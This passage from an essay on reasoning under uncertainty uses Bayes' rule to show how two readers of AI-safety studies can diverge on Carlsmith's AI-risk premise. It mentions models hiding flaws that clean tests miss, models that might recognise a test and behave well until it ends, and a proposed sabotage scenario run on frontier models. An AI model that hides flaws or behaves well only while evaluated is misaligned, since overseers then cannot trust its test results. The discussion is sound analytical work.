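The same evidence can widen a disagreement. Suppose two readers see that Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour to 3%. The first thinks this result is half as likely if Carlsmith's premise is true as if it is false, and lowers their estimate of the premise's probability from 20% to 11%. The second has read about hidden flaws and thinks that methods which only hide misbehaviour would produce scores this good. This reader considers the result twice as likely if the premise is true, and raises their estimate from 60% to 75%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and the gap between their estimates has grown from 40 to 64 percentage points.

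The critic seems to be right that the four studies don't single out 40% or anything close to it. They do rule out some positions. Anyone who thinks a model with clean test results must be safe has to explain the 25% that Dubiński and colleagues found. But the studies still leave a wide range of estimates open between 10 and 80%.

A record can still show *why* two people disagree. Suppose Eve gives the premise 69% and Finn gives it 14%.

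| Source of the difference | What their records would show | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Finn hasn't read the study on hidden flaws | He reads it and updates |
| Definitions | Eve counts flaws that nobody would ever trigger | She answers again using Carlsmith's definition |
| Starting assumptions | Same studies and definitions, but Eve started at 60% and Finn at 10% | Look for a test that both accept |

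In the last case, both think the studies multiply the odds by 1.5, which takes Eve from 60% to 69% and Finn from 10% to 14%. They disagreed before they read anything on the list, so sending them more papers of the same kind probably won't help. Someone who saw only the final estimates might have thought they disagreed about the studies and arranged a long debate about them.

This reply is limited because the record shows that Eve started at 60% but not whether that was a reasonable place to start. A starting point usually comes from years of reading and conversation that nobody wrote down. Carlsmith is unusually open about his. He suspects that specific visions of the future like his tend to be wrong, and he notes that the people he discusses AI risk with most are heavily selected for worrying about it. He says he tried to allow for such doubts "hazily", so readers know about them but can't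 tell how much they changed the 40%.

Evidence and starting assumptions are also hard to separate. How much a clean test result should count depends on whether one expects models to hide their flaws, which is one of the points the two sides dispute. If Eve works out her starting point only after reading the studies, she may choose one that makes her present estimate look reasonable.

Eve and Finn could make more progress by agreeing on a test before anyone runs it. They would have to agree on which way each result would count, as well as on whether the test is relevant. Suppose outsiders write a new sabotage scenario and run it on the next 12 frontier models. Eve and Finn both say in advance that a result of at most one saboteur would be four times as likely if the premise is false as if it is true. If that happens, Eve's estimate falls to 36% and Finn's to 4%, and the gap between them shrinks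 from 55 to 32 points. But if Eve thinks that advanced models will recognise any such test and behave well until it is over, she won't agree to the factor of four. They may then find no test before 2070 that both would accept as evidence.
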